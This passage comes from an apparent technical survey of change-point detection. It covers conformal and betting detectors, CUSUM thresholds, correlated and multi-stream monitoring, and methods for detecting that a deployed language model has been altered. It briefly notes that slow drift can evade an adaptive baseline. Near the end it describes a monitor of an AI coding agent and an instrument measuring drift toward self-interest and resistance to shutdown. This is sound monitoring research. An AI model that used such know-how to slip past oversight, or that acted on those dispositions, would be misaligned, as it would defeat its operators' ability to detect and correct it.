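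Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that standard conformal detectors can be slow to detect a change even when they have a long history of data before it. The delay of a single game can grow in proportion to the time before the change, and the delay of the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can grow with √γ, where γ is the mean time to false alarm. One cause is that these versions restart a game by dividing the current wealth by the wealth at an earlier time. This resets the total wealth but not how it is divided among bets, and after a period without change, most of it may be in bets that gain little when a change occurs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead start every new game with the original division.

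When their scores are learned from the data, these detectors have a delay of log γ / D to first order, the same as Lorden's bound for an analyst who knows both distributions. For normal data and a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, making false alarms ten times rarer adds 3.2 observations to log γ / D but multiplies √γ by 3.2. This result holds in the limit of late change-points, because the method must learn the baseline from the data before the change. In a simulation of that shift, the restarted method detected the latest change-point about 350 times as fast as a single game did.

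### WATCH

A conformal detector may respond to harmless changes as readily as to harmful ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the example of a system that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patient records. No alarm is needed if more of the patients are young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. But if a new microbe makes children severely ill, the predictions become dangerous even though the patients look the same on arrival.

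Their method, also called WATCH, runs two conformal detectors. One monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors the prediction errors, which requires the true outcomes. When the input detector passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs. It trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become.

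Suppose the old data contain two young patients, with prediction errors of 1 and 3, and two elderly patients, with errors of 5 and 7. Nine in ten new patients are young, including the next one, whose error is 2. WATCH defines the p-value as the share of errors that are larger than the new one, and we can count the new error itself as half. With equal weights, p is 3.5/5 = 0.7, so the error looks smaller than usual, and a long series of such patients would raise an alarm. But young patients are now 1.8 times as common as in the old data, and elderly patients 0.2 times as common. Weighting the errors by these factors gives p = 3.1/5.8 = 0.53, which is unremarkable.

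The two detectors together suggest a cause:

| Input detector | Error detector | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild shift in the inputs, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Shift in the inputs too extreme to adapt to |
| Detects nothing | Alarm | Change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

The middle diagnosis is the least certain, because the way outcomes depend on inputs may also have changed. The alarm could also come from poorly estimated weights, since the guarantee against false alarms holds only if the weights are correct.

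In a test on US medical-expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs after 500 observations in a way that did not harm the predictions. The standard conformal detector raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In another test, they brightened photographs. WATCH tolerated slight brightening of just under half the images, reacted without an alarm to stronger brightening of 60% of them, and raised an alarm when 70% were brightened at the strongest level. The photograph results are averages of only five runs, and the severity and the share of altered images increased together, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

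Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on changes in how outcomes depend on inputs, comparing it with a method that tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. The table gives average detection delays over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Tracking misses, same limit | WATCH, mean time to false alarm of 20,000 | Tracking misses, same mean time |
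|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict limit. Under the looser limit, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, although the paper describes its advantage as significant in general.

Prinster and colleagues found an error in the main theorem of the paper's first four versions while using the language model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. Weighted p-values are independent only under the extra condition that an observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. The condition holds for the input shifts that WATCH is designed to handle, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

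### Kernels and classifiers

Other detectors directly compare a recent batch of data with an older one. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two items, such as two images. If items resemble others in their own batch more than items in the other batch, the distributions probably differ. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the old batch, 0.7 within the new one and 0.4 between them, the usual statistic is 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5. It would be close to zero if nothing had changed. With a suitable kernel and enough data, this method can detect any difference between two distributions. But two batches of a thousand items have about two million pairs to compare, and repeating that after every observation takes a lot of computation.

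A classifier detector trains a model to tell recent items from old ones. If the model does better than chance on items it has not seen, the data has changed. This works well for text and images because the classifier finds the relevant differences by itself. The threshold is hard to set because many of these methods derive it by assuming a known or simple baseline.

### Learning what to bet on

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier with an e-detector. A conformal detector normally uses one score that the analyst fixes in advance. A narrow score misses unexpected changes, and a broad one is slow to respond to any particular change. In this method, the bettor can revise the score after every observation.

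The bettor first turns each past observation into numbers, then finds the split that best separates earlier observations from later ones. For embeddings, this is the best split from the offline version of Page's problem, applied to lists of numbers instead of single values. The bettor then trains a logistic regression to tell the two parts apart. The regression's output, between 0 and 1, is the witness function f, which should be high for observations after the change.

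To make the game fair, the bettor would need the average of f under the baseline, which is unknown. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a calibration sample of m old observations Z₁ to Zₘ. The wealth factor for a new observation is

$$L_t=1+\lambda\Bigl(f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_t(Z_i)\Bigr)$$

and the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion combines the factors. They set λ to 0.5. If a new review has a witness value of 0.9 and the calibration reviews average 0.3, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3. The bettor may use any past data from the stream to choose f, but must not look at the new observation or the calibration sample. A classifier trained on the calibration sample would recognise those examples as old, and ordinary new observations would then seem to have changed.

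The experiments compare four bettors that differ in how they turn observations into numbers:

- The embedding bettor uses a neural network that gives similar items similar lists of 384 or 512 numbers.
- The sparse-feature bettor compresses the embedding into 32 features, of which at most three are active for any item.
- The concept bettor asks the language model GPT-4.1-mini for key phrases from each observation and groups them into topics. The model then proposes yes-or-no questions about the topics whose frequency has shifted, and answers them for each observation.
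- The ensemble averages the e-detectors of the embedding and concept bettors, which gives another valid e-detector.

### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

In the first three experiments, Zhou and colleagues created the change by altering how often an attribute occurred. Each stream had 50 observations before the change and 300 after it, and the bettors placed no bets during the first 30 observations.

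| Stream | Change | Fastest bettor | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Concepts | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble | Concepts |
| Edits to clinical notes | Software update | Ensemble and embeddings | Sparse features and concepts |

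On the reviews, the concept bettor soon learned questions such as whether the review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the change only slightly later than a fixed detector that used the true difference between the two sets of reviews. Another fixed detector, which compared reviews with a written description of the change, was surprisingly slow to detect it. Knowing what will change helps little if the description doesn't match how the embedding represents it. For the white crowns, the concept bettor sometimes learned the opposite question, whether the bird has a dark head, which works just as well.

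The fourth experiment used an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes of medical visits, at the University of California, San Francisco. Each observation was the set of edits a rheumatology clinician made to a draft before signing it. The vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing the details. The researchers used 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after.

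All the adaptive bettors were much faster than the fixed detectors. The update had changed the structure of the drafts and made them more concise, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that a broad change like this shows up sooner in embeddings than in answers to a handful of questions. The concepts were more useful for explaining the change. Of the 72 final concepts from 18 streams, 46 concerned unneeded content, and the average share of notes they applied to fell from 79% to 60%. The average for concepts about clinical corrections rose from 56% to 61%. Rheumatologists also reported better structure and less unnecessary text. However, their reports had helped define the themes into which GPT-4.1-mini sorted the concepts, so the agreement is only partly independent.

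The hospital's operations team found the concept bettor more helpful for deciding what to do next, but it costs more to run. The median cost per stream was $2.26 for the reviews and $13.59 for the clinical notes. The median running time was 27 minutes per stream.

These results show which methods respond fastest, but not how a monitor would have performed in the clinic that February. The researchers built many streams by drawing notes at random from the two periods. Each stream used 150 of the same 190 later notes, so the streams overlap heavily. When a detector raised no alarm, the researchers recorded one at the end of the stream, which makes the slowest detectors look better than they are.

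### Thirty calibration examples and independent data

Zhou and colleagues prove that the mean time to false alarm is at least 1/α in the limit as the calibration sample grows. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how large the sample must be. With 30 examples, the estimated average of the witness function can easily be off by 0.05. If it is too low by that much, a stake of 0.5 gains 2.5% per observation on average, even when nothing has changed. If the witness function stayed fixed, the expected total wealth would reach 300 after 86 observations, instead of the 300 observations it would take with an exact estimate.

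They checked the problem on 2,000 simulated streams without a change, using calibration samples of 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 examples. The mean time to false alarm fell short of the target only for samples of 10 with a target of 10,000. But each stream had its own calibration sample, so in the mean, samples that delay false alarms can offset samples that hasten them. An operator has only one sample and can't rely on this averaging. The spread of the alarm times is more reassuring, because with 30 examples and a target of 300 it was similar to the spread for a detector given the exact average. The simulated data were simple scores and five-dimensional normal values, so the results may not hold for every kind of text.

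The theorem also assumes independent observations, and the experiments drew notes at random, so they came in no particular order. In a real clinic, notes by the same doctor may arrive in batches. A bettor that learns the doctor's habits from the first few notes can profit from the next few, even if nothing has changed. E-detectors in general allow such dependence, but only if the bet is fair given the recent past, whereas a calibration sample estimates the overall average. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier answers and the sources a system consults change over time. Xie suggests looking instead for a change in the distribution of a score given the past.

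The concept bettor also requires the language model that answers its questions to stay the same. If the provider replaces GPT-4.1-mini with a new version, the answers may shift and raise an alarm even though the notes have not changed.

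## Setting thresholds and baselines on real streams

Thirty calibration examples may be too few for a betting detector, and the CUSUM is just as sensitive to a badly measured baseline. The tables and formulas for setting its threshold assume a known baseline and independent observations. Both assumptions usually fail to some degree on real streams, which can change the mean time to false alarm several-fold.

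### Errors in the baseline

Siegmund's approximation gives a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 a mean time to false alarm of about 938 observations. If the analyst sets the baseline mean 0.2 standard deviations too low, every ordinary observation looks 0.2 standard deviations too high, and the mean time to false alarm drops to about 199. An error of this size is typical when the baseline is estimated from 25 observations, because their average has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 standard deviations. The table applies the same formula to larger samples.

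| Baseline observations | Standard error of the mean | Mean time to false alarm, baseline one standard error too low | Same, one standard error too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 199 | 5,715 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 415 | 2,259 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 720 | 1,231 |

An analyst who sets the baseline too high gets few false alarms but waits longer to detect real changes. If the baseline is 0.2 standard deviations too high, the average wait to detect a rise of one standard deviation grows from about 10 observations to 15.

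Averaging over possible baselines is misleading here. The two figures for 25 observations average 2,957, three times the intended value, but one of the two analysts gets a false alarm every 199 observations. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average time to an alarm increases.

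Underestimating the standard deviation by 10%, a typical error with 50 observations, also cuts the mean time to false alarm from 938 to about 390. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites an example from a 1998 book by Hawkins and Olwell in which estimating the variance changed the mean time to false alarm by a factor of about a hundred.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUMs with an estimated mean and standard deviation and a target average of 100 observations between false alarms. Only about half met the target. With 50 baseline observations, more than a fifth averaged fewer than 50 observations before a false alarm.

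Their remedy is to raise the threshold by an amount based on the baseline sample. The method treats the 50 observations as the true distribution and draws 1,000 artificial baselines of 50 from them. For each one, it compares the threshold an analyst would choose from that baseline with the threshold actually needed. It then raises the real threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the cases. In the simulations, about 90% of the adjusted CUSUMs met the target, and the detection delay increased only slightly. Resampling the data directly also worked fairly well on skewed data, where a version that assumed normality missed its guarantee. However, a target of 100 is modest. For much longer times between false alarms, the threshold depends more on rare values, and 50 observations contain little information about them.

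Another solution is the self-starting CUSUM (Hawkins, 1987). It standardizes each observation with the mean and standard deviation of all the earlier ones, then corrects for the uncertainty in those estimates. If the data are normal, the results are independent and standard normal, so the ordinary thresholds apply after as few as three warm-up observations. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer (2015) objected that analysts with different warm-up data would still have different false alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, replied that this happens only if an analyst restarts from the same warm-up data after every alarm. With fresh data each time, the average false alarm rate over many restarts equals the intended rate.

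The reply is correct, but it helps most where restarts are frequent. A monitor that should raise one false alarm in ten years will use only one or two warm-up samples in its lifetime, so its operator has more reason to care about the particular sample in use. The simplest protection is a larger baseline. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a chart of the variance, and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) gives the same figure for a chart of the ratio of two measurements. According to the table above, even 100 observations leave considerable uncertainty for a CUSUM of the mean.

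### Correlated observations

Sensor readings taken in quick succession are correlated, but a CUSUM treats them as independent. If the correlation between neighbouring readings is φ and decays geometrically as readings get further apart, the variance of a long sum is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times its value for independent data, or three times at φ = 0.5.

Johnson and Langeland, in *A Linear Combination Test for Detecting Serial Correlation in Multivariate Samples*, calculate how serial correlation affects a chart of averages with limits at two standard errors. With independent data, 5% of the averages fall outside the limits. The share rises to 14% at a correlation of 0.3, 25% at 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. They add that Johnson and Bagshaw found in 1974 that serial correlation similarly worsens the time a CUSUM takes to raise an alarm. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length*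 (1996) derives a formula showing that, on a related chart, the mean time to false alarm also falls as positive correlation increases.

Correlation also makes the baseline less precise. At φ = 0.5, the average of 100 observations is only as precise as the average of 33 independent ones.

A common remedy is to fit a model that predicts each observation from the previous ones and run the CUSUM on the forecast errors, which are independent if the model is right. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) points out that forecast errors are harder to interpret than the original measurements. They also show a shift less clearly, because the model soon starts to predict the new level. At φ = 0.5, a lasting increase of one standard deviation raises the forecast errors by only 0.58 of their own standard deviation after the first observation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and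 h = 5 then needs about 28 observations to detect the increase instead of 10. A smaller k would help, but much of the loss is unavoidable, since each correlated observation carries less new information.

The other usual remedy is to keep the original measurements and find a higher threshold by simulating correlated data that contain no change. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) provides tables for a common model, an autoregressive process with added measurement error. With either remedy, the threshold will be wrong if φ is estimated badly.

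### Baselines that absorb the change

A baseline that updates continuously becomes more precise with time, but after a change it also includes the new data. Suppose a CUSUM with k = 0.5 compares each observation with the average of all earlier ones, and the mean rises by one standard deviation after n observations. After another n observations, the average has moved halfway to the new level. The remaining difference of 0.5 standard deviations equals k, so the sum stops rising and then tends to fall.

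If the change comes after n observations, the sum has by then climbed by about 0.2n on average. For n = 100, that is about 20, far above a threshold of 5. For n = 25, it is about 5, so whether there is an alarm depends largely on chance.

*Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem with a running baseline in a simulated robot swarm. The robots drive over a floor of black and white tiles and decide which colour is in the majority. Halfway through a 20-minute run, the majority changes. Each robot runs a CUSUM on the colours it samples or receives from other robots, and discards its old estimate when the CUSUM raises an alarm. The baseline is the estimated share of white tiles since the last reset. After a change, the baseline drifted toward the new share and the CUSUM stalled, so detection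 depended on how many samples the robot already had.

The study compared the CUSUM with DBBCPD, a Bayesian decision method that finds changes by repeatedly running PELT on the stored samples. DBBCPD is not the run-length method of Adams and MacKay. The CUSUM needs 40 bytes of memory and the same small amount of computation for every sample. In an earlier study, DBBCPD used 82 kilobytes for 600 samples, more than the 32 kilobytes on a common small robot. Its total computation grows with the square of the number of samples.

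In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were real, and each cell gives the CUSUM's figure first and DBBCPD's second.

| Communication | Change in the share of white tiles | Average delay, in seconds | Precision | Changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among all 5 robots | 0.4 | 20 / 21 | 65% / 20% | 100% / 100% |
| Among all 5 robots | 0.2 | 49 / 50 | 55% / 20% | 99% / 96% |
| Among all 5 robots | 0.1 | 131 / 93 | 52% / 13% | 88% / 98% |
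| Short range, 8 robots | 0.4 | 62 / 81 | 56% / 97% | 98% / 100% |
| Short range, 8 robots | 0.2 | 147 / 135 | 51% / 74% | 94% / 92% |
| Short range, 8 robots | 0.1 | 214 / 199 | 48% / 57% | 78% / 78% |

The saving in memory and computation is clear, but neither method consistently detects changes sooner. The delays exclude missed changes, and the two methods had different false alarm rates, so small differences in delay mean little. In DBBCPD, a robot also resets when enough of its neighbours do, which probably helps false alarms spread when all the robots can communicate.

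An operator can prevent a baseline from absorbing a change by freezing it after a calibration period or by leaving out the most recent observations. The version of FOCuS that estimates the baseline does so by using only the data before each possible change-point. None of these methods helps if the change came before calibration ended. If a fifth of the calibration data were collected after a rise of one standard deviation, the baseline mean is 0.2 standard deviations too high, which delays detection of that rise as much as an estimation error of the same size.

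### Slow drift

Many faults develop gradually. Basseville and Nikiforov mention navigation systems, in which small sensor faults build up into serious errors in an aircraft's estimated position. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline can detect such a drift even though its formula assumes a sudden jump. If the mean rises by 0.01 standard deviations per observation and we ignore noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 begins to climb after 50 observations and raises the alarm after about 82, when the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations too high. Roberts's weighted average also detects the drift if its limits stay fixed.

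A baseline that follows recent data mostly adapts to drift. If the mean rises by 0.01 per observation, a moving average that gives the newest observation a weight of 5% lags about 20 observations behind, so the observations exceed it by only 0.2 on average. The CUSUM then raises an alarm about every 199 observations, however far the mean has moved. With a drift ten times slower, the difference is 0.02, and alarms are hardly more frequent than when nothing changes. An average of all past data adapts less, because it lags further and further behind a steady drift. The random-walk model in the Bayesian online method also adapts to drift.

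Someone who controls the data and wants to avoid detection can exploit an adaptive baseline by making the change slowly enough.

A fixed baseline is better than an adaptive one for catching gradual drift, but it also raises alarms for harmless trends such as seasonal patterns. Running a fast adaptive detector alongside a slow one with a fixed baseline covers both sudden and gradual changes, but produces more false alarms.

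### Many streams

A company that monitors 1,000 streams, each with a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 observations, gets a false alarm about once every ten observations per stream. If each stream produces one observation per minute, that is about 144 false alarms a day.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted false alarm rate among the streams. With 1,000 streams and one false alarm allowed every 10,000 steps overall, each detector needs a mean time to false alarm of 10 million steps. Detection delay grows only logarithmically with that time, so the correction adds about 14 observations to the delay for a shift of one standard deviation, but about 1,400 for a shift a tenth of that size.

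Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. For 1,000 streams, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/1,000, where q is the permitted share. It then raises an alarm for that stream and all those before it. With q = 10%, a single alarm requires a p-value of at most 0.0001, but ten alarms require only that the tenth smallest be at most 0.001. The method is therefore useful when many streams change together. When no stream has changed, every alarm is false, and an operator who applies the method at every step may have false alarms in one step out of ten.

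If a change is likely to affect many streams, it is better to combine their evidence before testing. If 100 independent streams each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, their divergences add up to 0.5, the same as for one stream that shifts by one standard deviation. The combined statistic is much less sensitive to a change in only one stream, because it also includes the noise of the other 99.

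*Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) standardizes all the series in a panel by an estimated normal pattern, then runs a separate two-sided CUSUM on each. Sharing a baseline reduces the data needed, but an error in it affects every detector and may cause false alarms in all of them at once.

### Observation time and clock time

The CUSUM subtracts its allowance once per observation, however much time has passed. Other monitors keep a score that decays over time, for example by half every few minutes. The two designs can be made to behave alike only if observations arrive at a constant rate.

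In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested a monitor of the second kind on 20 recorded runs in which an AI agent fixed software bugs. The monitor raises a "frustration" score after signs of trouble, lets it decay with a half-life of 150 seconds, and gives an alarm whenever the score is at least 0.7. Modgil replayed the same actions with different intervals between them.

| Seconds between actions | Runs in which the score reached 0.7 | Median number of alarms per run |
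|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 |

The agent behaved identically in every row. A simpler score, which rises by 0.15 after each error and has the same half-life, shows why the interval between actions matters so much. Five errors in quick succession take the score past the alarm threshold of 0.7. When actions are a minute apart, the score decays by 24% between them, so even if every action fails, it levels off at 0.62 and never raises an alarm.

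Modgil's CUSUM raised the same alarms on these errors whatever the time interval, because its formula does not include time. But it was not a good detector, since it fired 26 times in a typical run and the runs had only 25 to 59 actions. It treated an error rate of 10% as the dividing line, while the actual rates ranged from 9% to 64%. Modgil also measured a median of 1.5 seconds between actions, but with a small model on small projects. According to a correction to the paper, a production system acted more slowly, and the score never reached its maximum in that system's shorter sessions.

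Counting observations has its own drawback, because operators experience false alarms and delays in clock time. A CUSUM with a mean time to false alarm of 938 observations raises a false alarm about once a day on a service with 1,000 requests a day, and about once every three months on one with 10. A detector that monitors only the content of requests also misses changes in their rate, so an operator who cares about the rate has to monitor the intervals between requests as a separate stream.

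Siemensma and colleagues adjust the threshold to the speed of the stream. Times to a false alarm are roughly exponentially distributed, so for a probability p of a false alarm within N samples, the mean time to false alarm must be

$$\frac{N}{-\log(1-p)}$$

Each robot estimates N, the number of samples it will take during the mission, from its recent sampling rate and the mission's length, then uses N to set its threshold. For a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 samples, the mean time between false alarms must be about 995,000 samples. If the stream slows to a tenth of its speed, the required mean falls to 99,500 samples and the robot can lower its threshold, which recovers a small part of the extra detection delay caused by slower sampling.

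## Detecting that a deployed language model has been altered

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic had kept the model's name and had not meant to change its behaviour. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests across servers made this worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then two more faults had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes excluded the most probable next word from selection.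 The company opened an investigation in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September.

The complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect with any evaluation. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, but only 60% when requests are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79.84%. By Lorden's formula, a detector that raises one false alarm in ten million questions needs about two million questions to detect the drop. If 16% are misrouted, accuracy falls to 76.8%, and the detector needs about 5,000 questions.

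### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

People outside the company that runs a model can only send it prompts and study the answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 this way. They gave the March and June versions the same 1,000 numbers and asked them to work out step by step whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

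The June version of GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called almost every number composite. Because the first version of the study had tested only primes, the essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that both versions of GPT-4 were guessing. It argued that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

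The 84.0% comes from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the March version did better than chance. But when Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to reason, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. Most of the drop came from the June version not following that instruction. This change in behaviour could break a customer's software, but it is weak evidence of lost ability.

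The study compared two versions that OpenAI listed separately, so the researchers knew where to look for a change. *ChatLog* (2023) came closer to change-point detection by testing ChatGPT repeatedly through the year. The results shifted noticeably twice, between March and April and between June and July. In the first shift, the score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58% to 48%.

### Tracking log-probabilities

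Running a benchmark every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test, LT, which needs only one token of output. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then usually draws one at random. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer, which reveal far more about the model than the token alone.

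LT sends the letter "x" and records the log-probabilities for the first token of the answer. These vary a little even when the model is the same, because a server processes each request together with other people's, and successive requests may go to different chips. LT therefore averages ten samples from each of two periods and measures the difference between the two sets of averages. It then shuffles the twenty samples between the periods many times. If few of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

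To compare LT with other methods, the researchers made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They made some by training on up to 512 extra examples, and others by removing weights or adding random noise to them. In the table, accuracy is the probability that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The last two rows come from a later study with nine models.

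| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ALG | Marks on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MET | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| LT | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| MET, with randomness switched off | Answers to a set of prompts | 0.88 | $67 |
| B3IT | First tokens on 5 prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

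The costs are not quite comparable, because those for LT, MMLU-ALG and the original MET cover one answer to each prompt per hour, while B3IT's $2.20 covers all 15 answers it uses in a test. The accuracy figures for the first three methods come from comparing two sets of ten answers. Collecting a new set of ten every hour would cost about $1.40 a year with LT.

LT's main limitation is access. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 23% of endpoints return log-probabilities. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

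### B3IT

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). The method needs only the tokens a model outputs and works in four steps.

1. Send many one-token prompts, three times each, with the temperature set to zero. The temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of a token, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable one. Keep five prompts that nevertheless produce different first tokens. On these "border inputs", two or more tokens are practically tied for first place.
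2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each first token appears.
3. Later, send each prompt three more times.
4. Compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a prompt gave two tokens equally often and now gives only one, the distance is 0.5. Average the distance over the five prompts, and report a change if the average is too large.

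A tie makes a small change visible because it takes very little to break it. Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a score. If only two tokens matter and the first leads by d, its probability at temperature T is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a small alteration to the model then puts the first ahead by 0.01. The table shows how the effect on the answers depends on temperature. The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

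| Temperature | Probability of the first token, before | After | Evidence per answer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 0.000012 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 0.0012 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 0.69 |

If the first token's score had instead been ahead by 1 from the start, its probability at temperature 0.01 would be practically 100% both before and after the alteration, and the answers would give no sign of the change. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that as the temperature goes to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks to zero for prompts without a tie and grows without limit for tied prompts, except under rare alterations that move the tied scores equally.

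Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes them more common, and small variations between servers can resolve a near-tie either way. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, using a few thousand short requests at most. The method doesn't work on the rest, including two that hide the start of the model's output.

In the test on altered open models, B3IT was about as accurate as MET at a thirtieth of the cost. It scored 0.87 even when the alteration was one training step on one example. But its sensitivity also depends on the alteration reaching most requests. If 16% of requests went to a faulty server that always broke the tie in the same direction, a 50:50 split would become 58:42, and three answers would all agree 27% of the time instead of 25%. B3IT would therefore probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault for a long time.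 Anthropic reports that follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so one monitor might have encountered the fault constantly and another not at all.

### Twenty-three days on 53 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT daily for 23 days on 53 commercial endpoints. They counted a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition.

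Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the provider began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Two of the other changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for that model to a newer version on 23 January, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done the same, though neither has confirmed it.

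In the confirmed case, a model was replaced with one twice its size, which is about the easiest alteration to detect, so the case does not test B3IT's sensitivity to small ones. The unexplained changes might be new versions, settings that are cheaper to run, or new hardware, all of which can alter the answers. Without a list of the actual changes, nobody can tell how many B3IT missed.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports using LT to monitor 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. LT detected 9 changes at the provider Fireworks, or 2.2 per endpoint per year, and 11 at Chutes, or 0.8. B3IT's eight changes work out to 2.4 per endpoint per year. The comparison is rough because the two studies monitored different endpoints at different times, but both suggest that a customer who uses a model for a year should expect it to change at least once.

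### Drift in a model's dispositions

B3IT and LT react to any alteration, harmless or not. An operator may care more about whether a model has become more likely to help with crimes or resist being shut down. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures such tendencies with sets of questions. The self-interest set has 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether the model would take more resources or freedom than its task needs. Another set tests whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and a third contains 35 harmful requests. A second language model judges whether each answer is acceptable ("aligned").

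Kaplan first measured how much the results vary when nothing has changed, by having each of 40 versions and settings of the models answer all the questions twice. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the variation came from the tested models rather than the judge, so asking more questions improves precision more than finding a better judge.

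Next, Kaplan created changes of known strength by training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of training answers that were subtly harmful ranged from none to all. Training on harmless data can also change a model, so Kaplan compared each altered model with a copy trained only on correct answers. The table shows the drop in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

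| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning before it answers | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, answering directly | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
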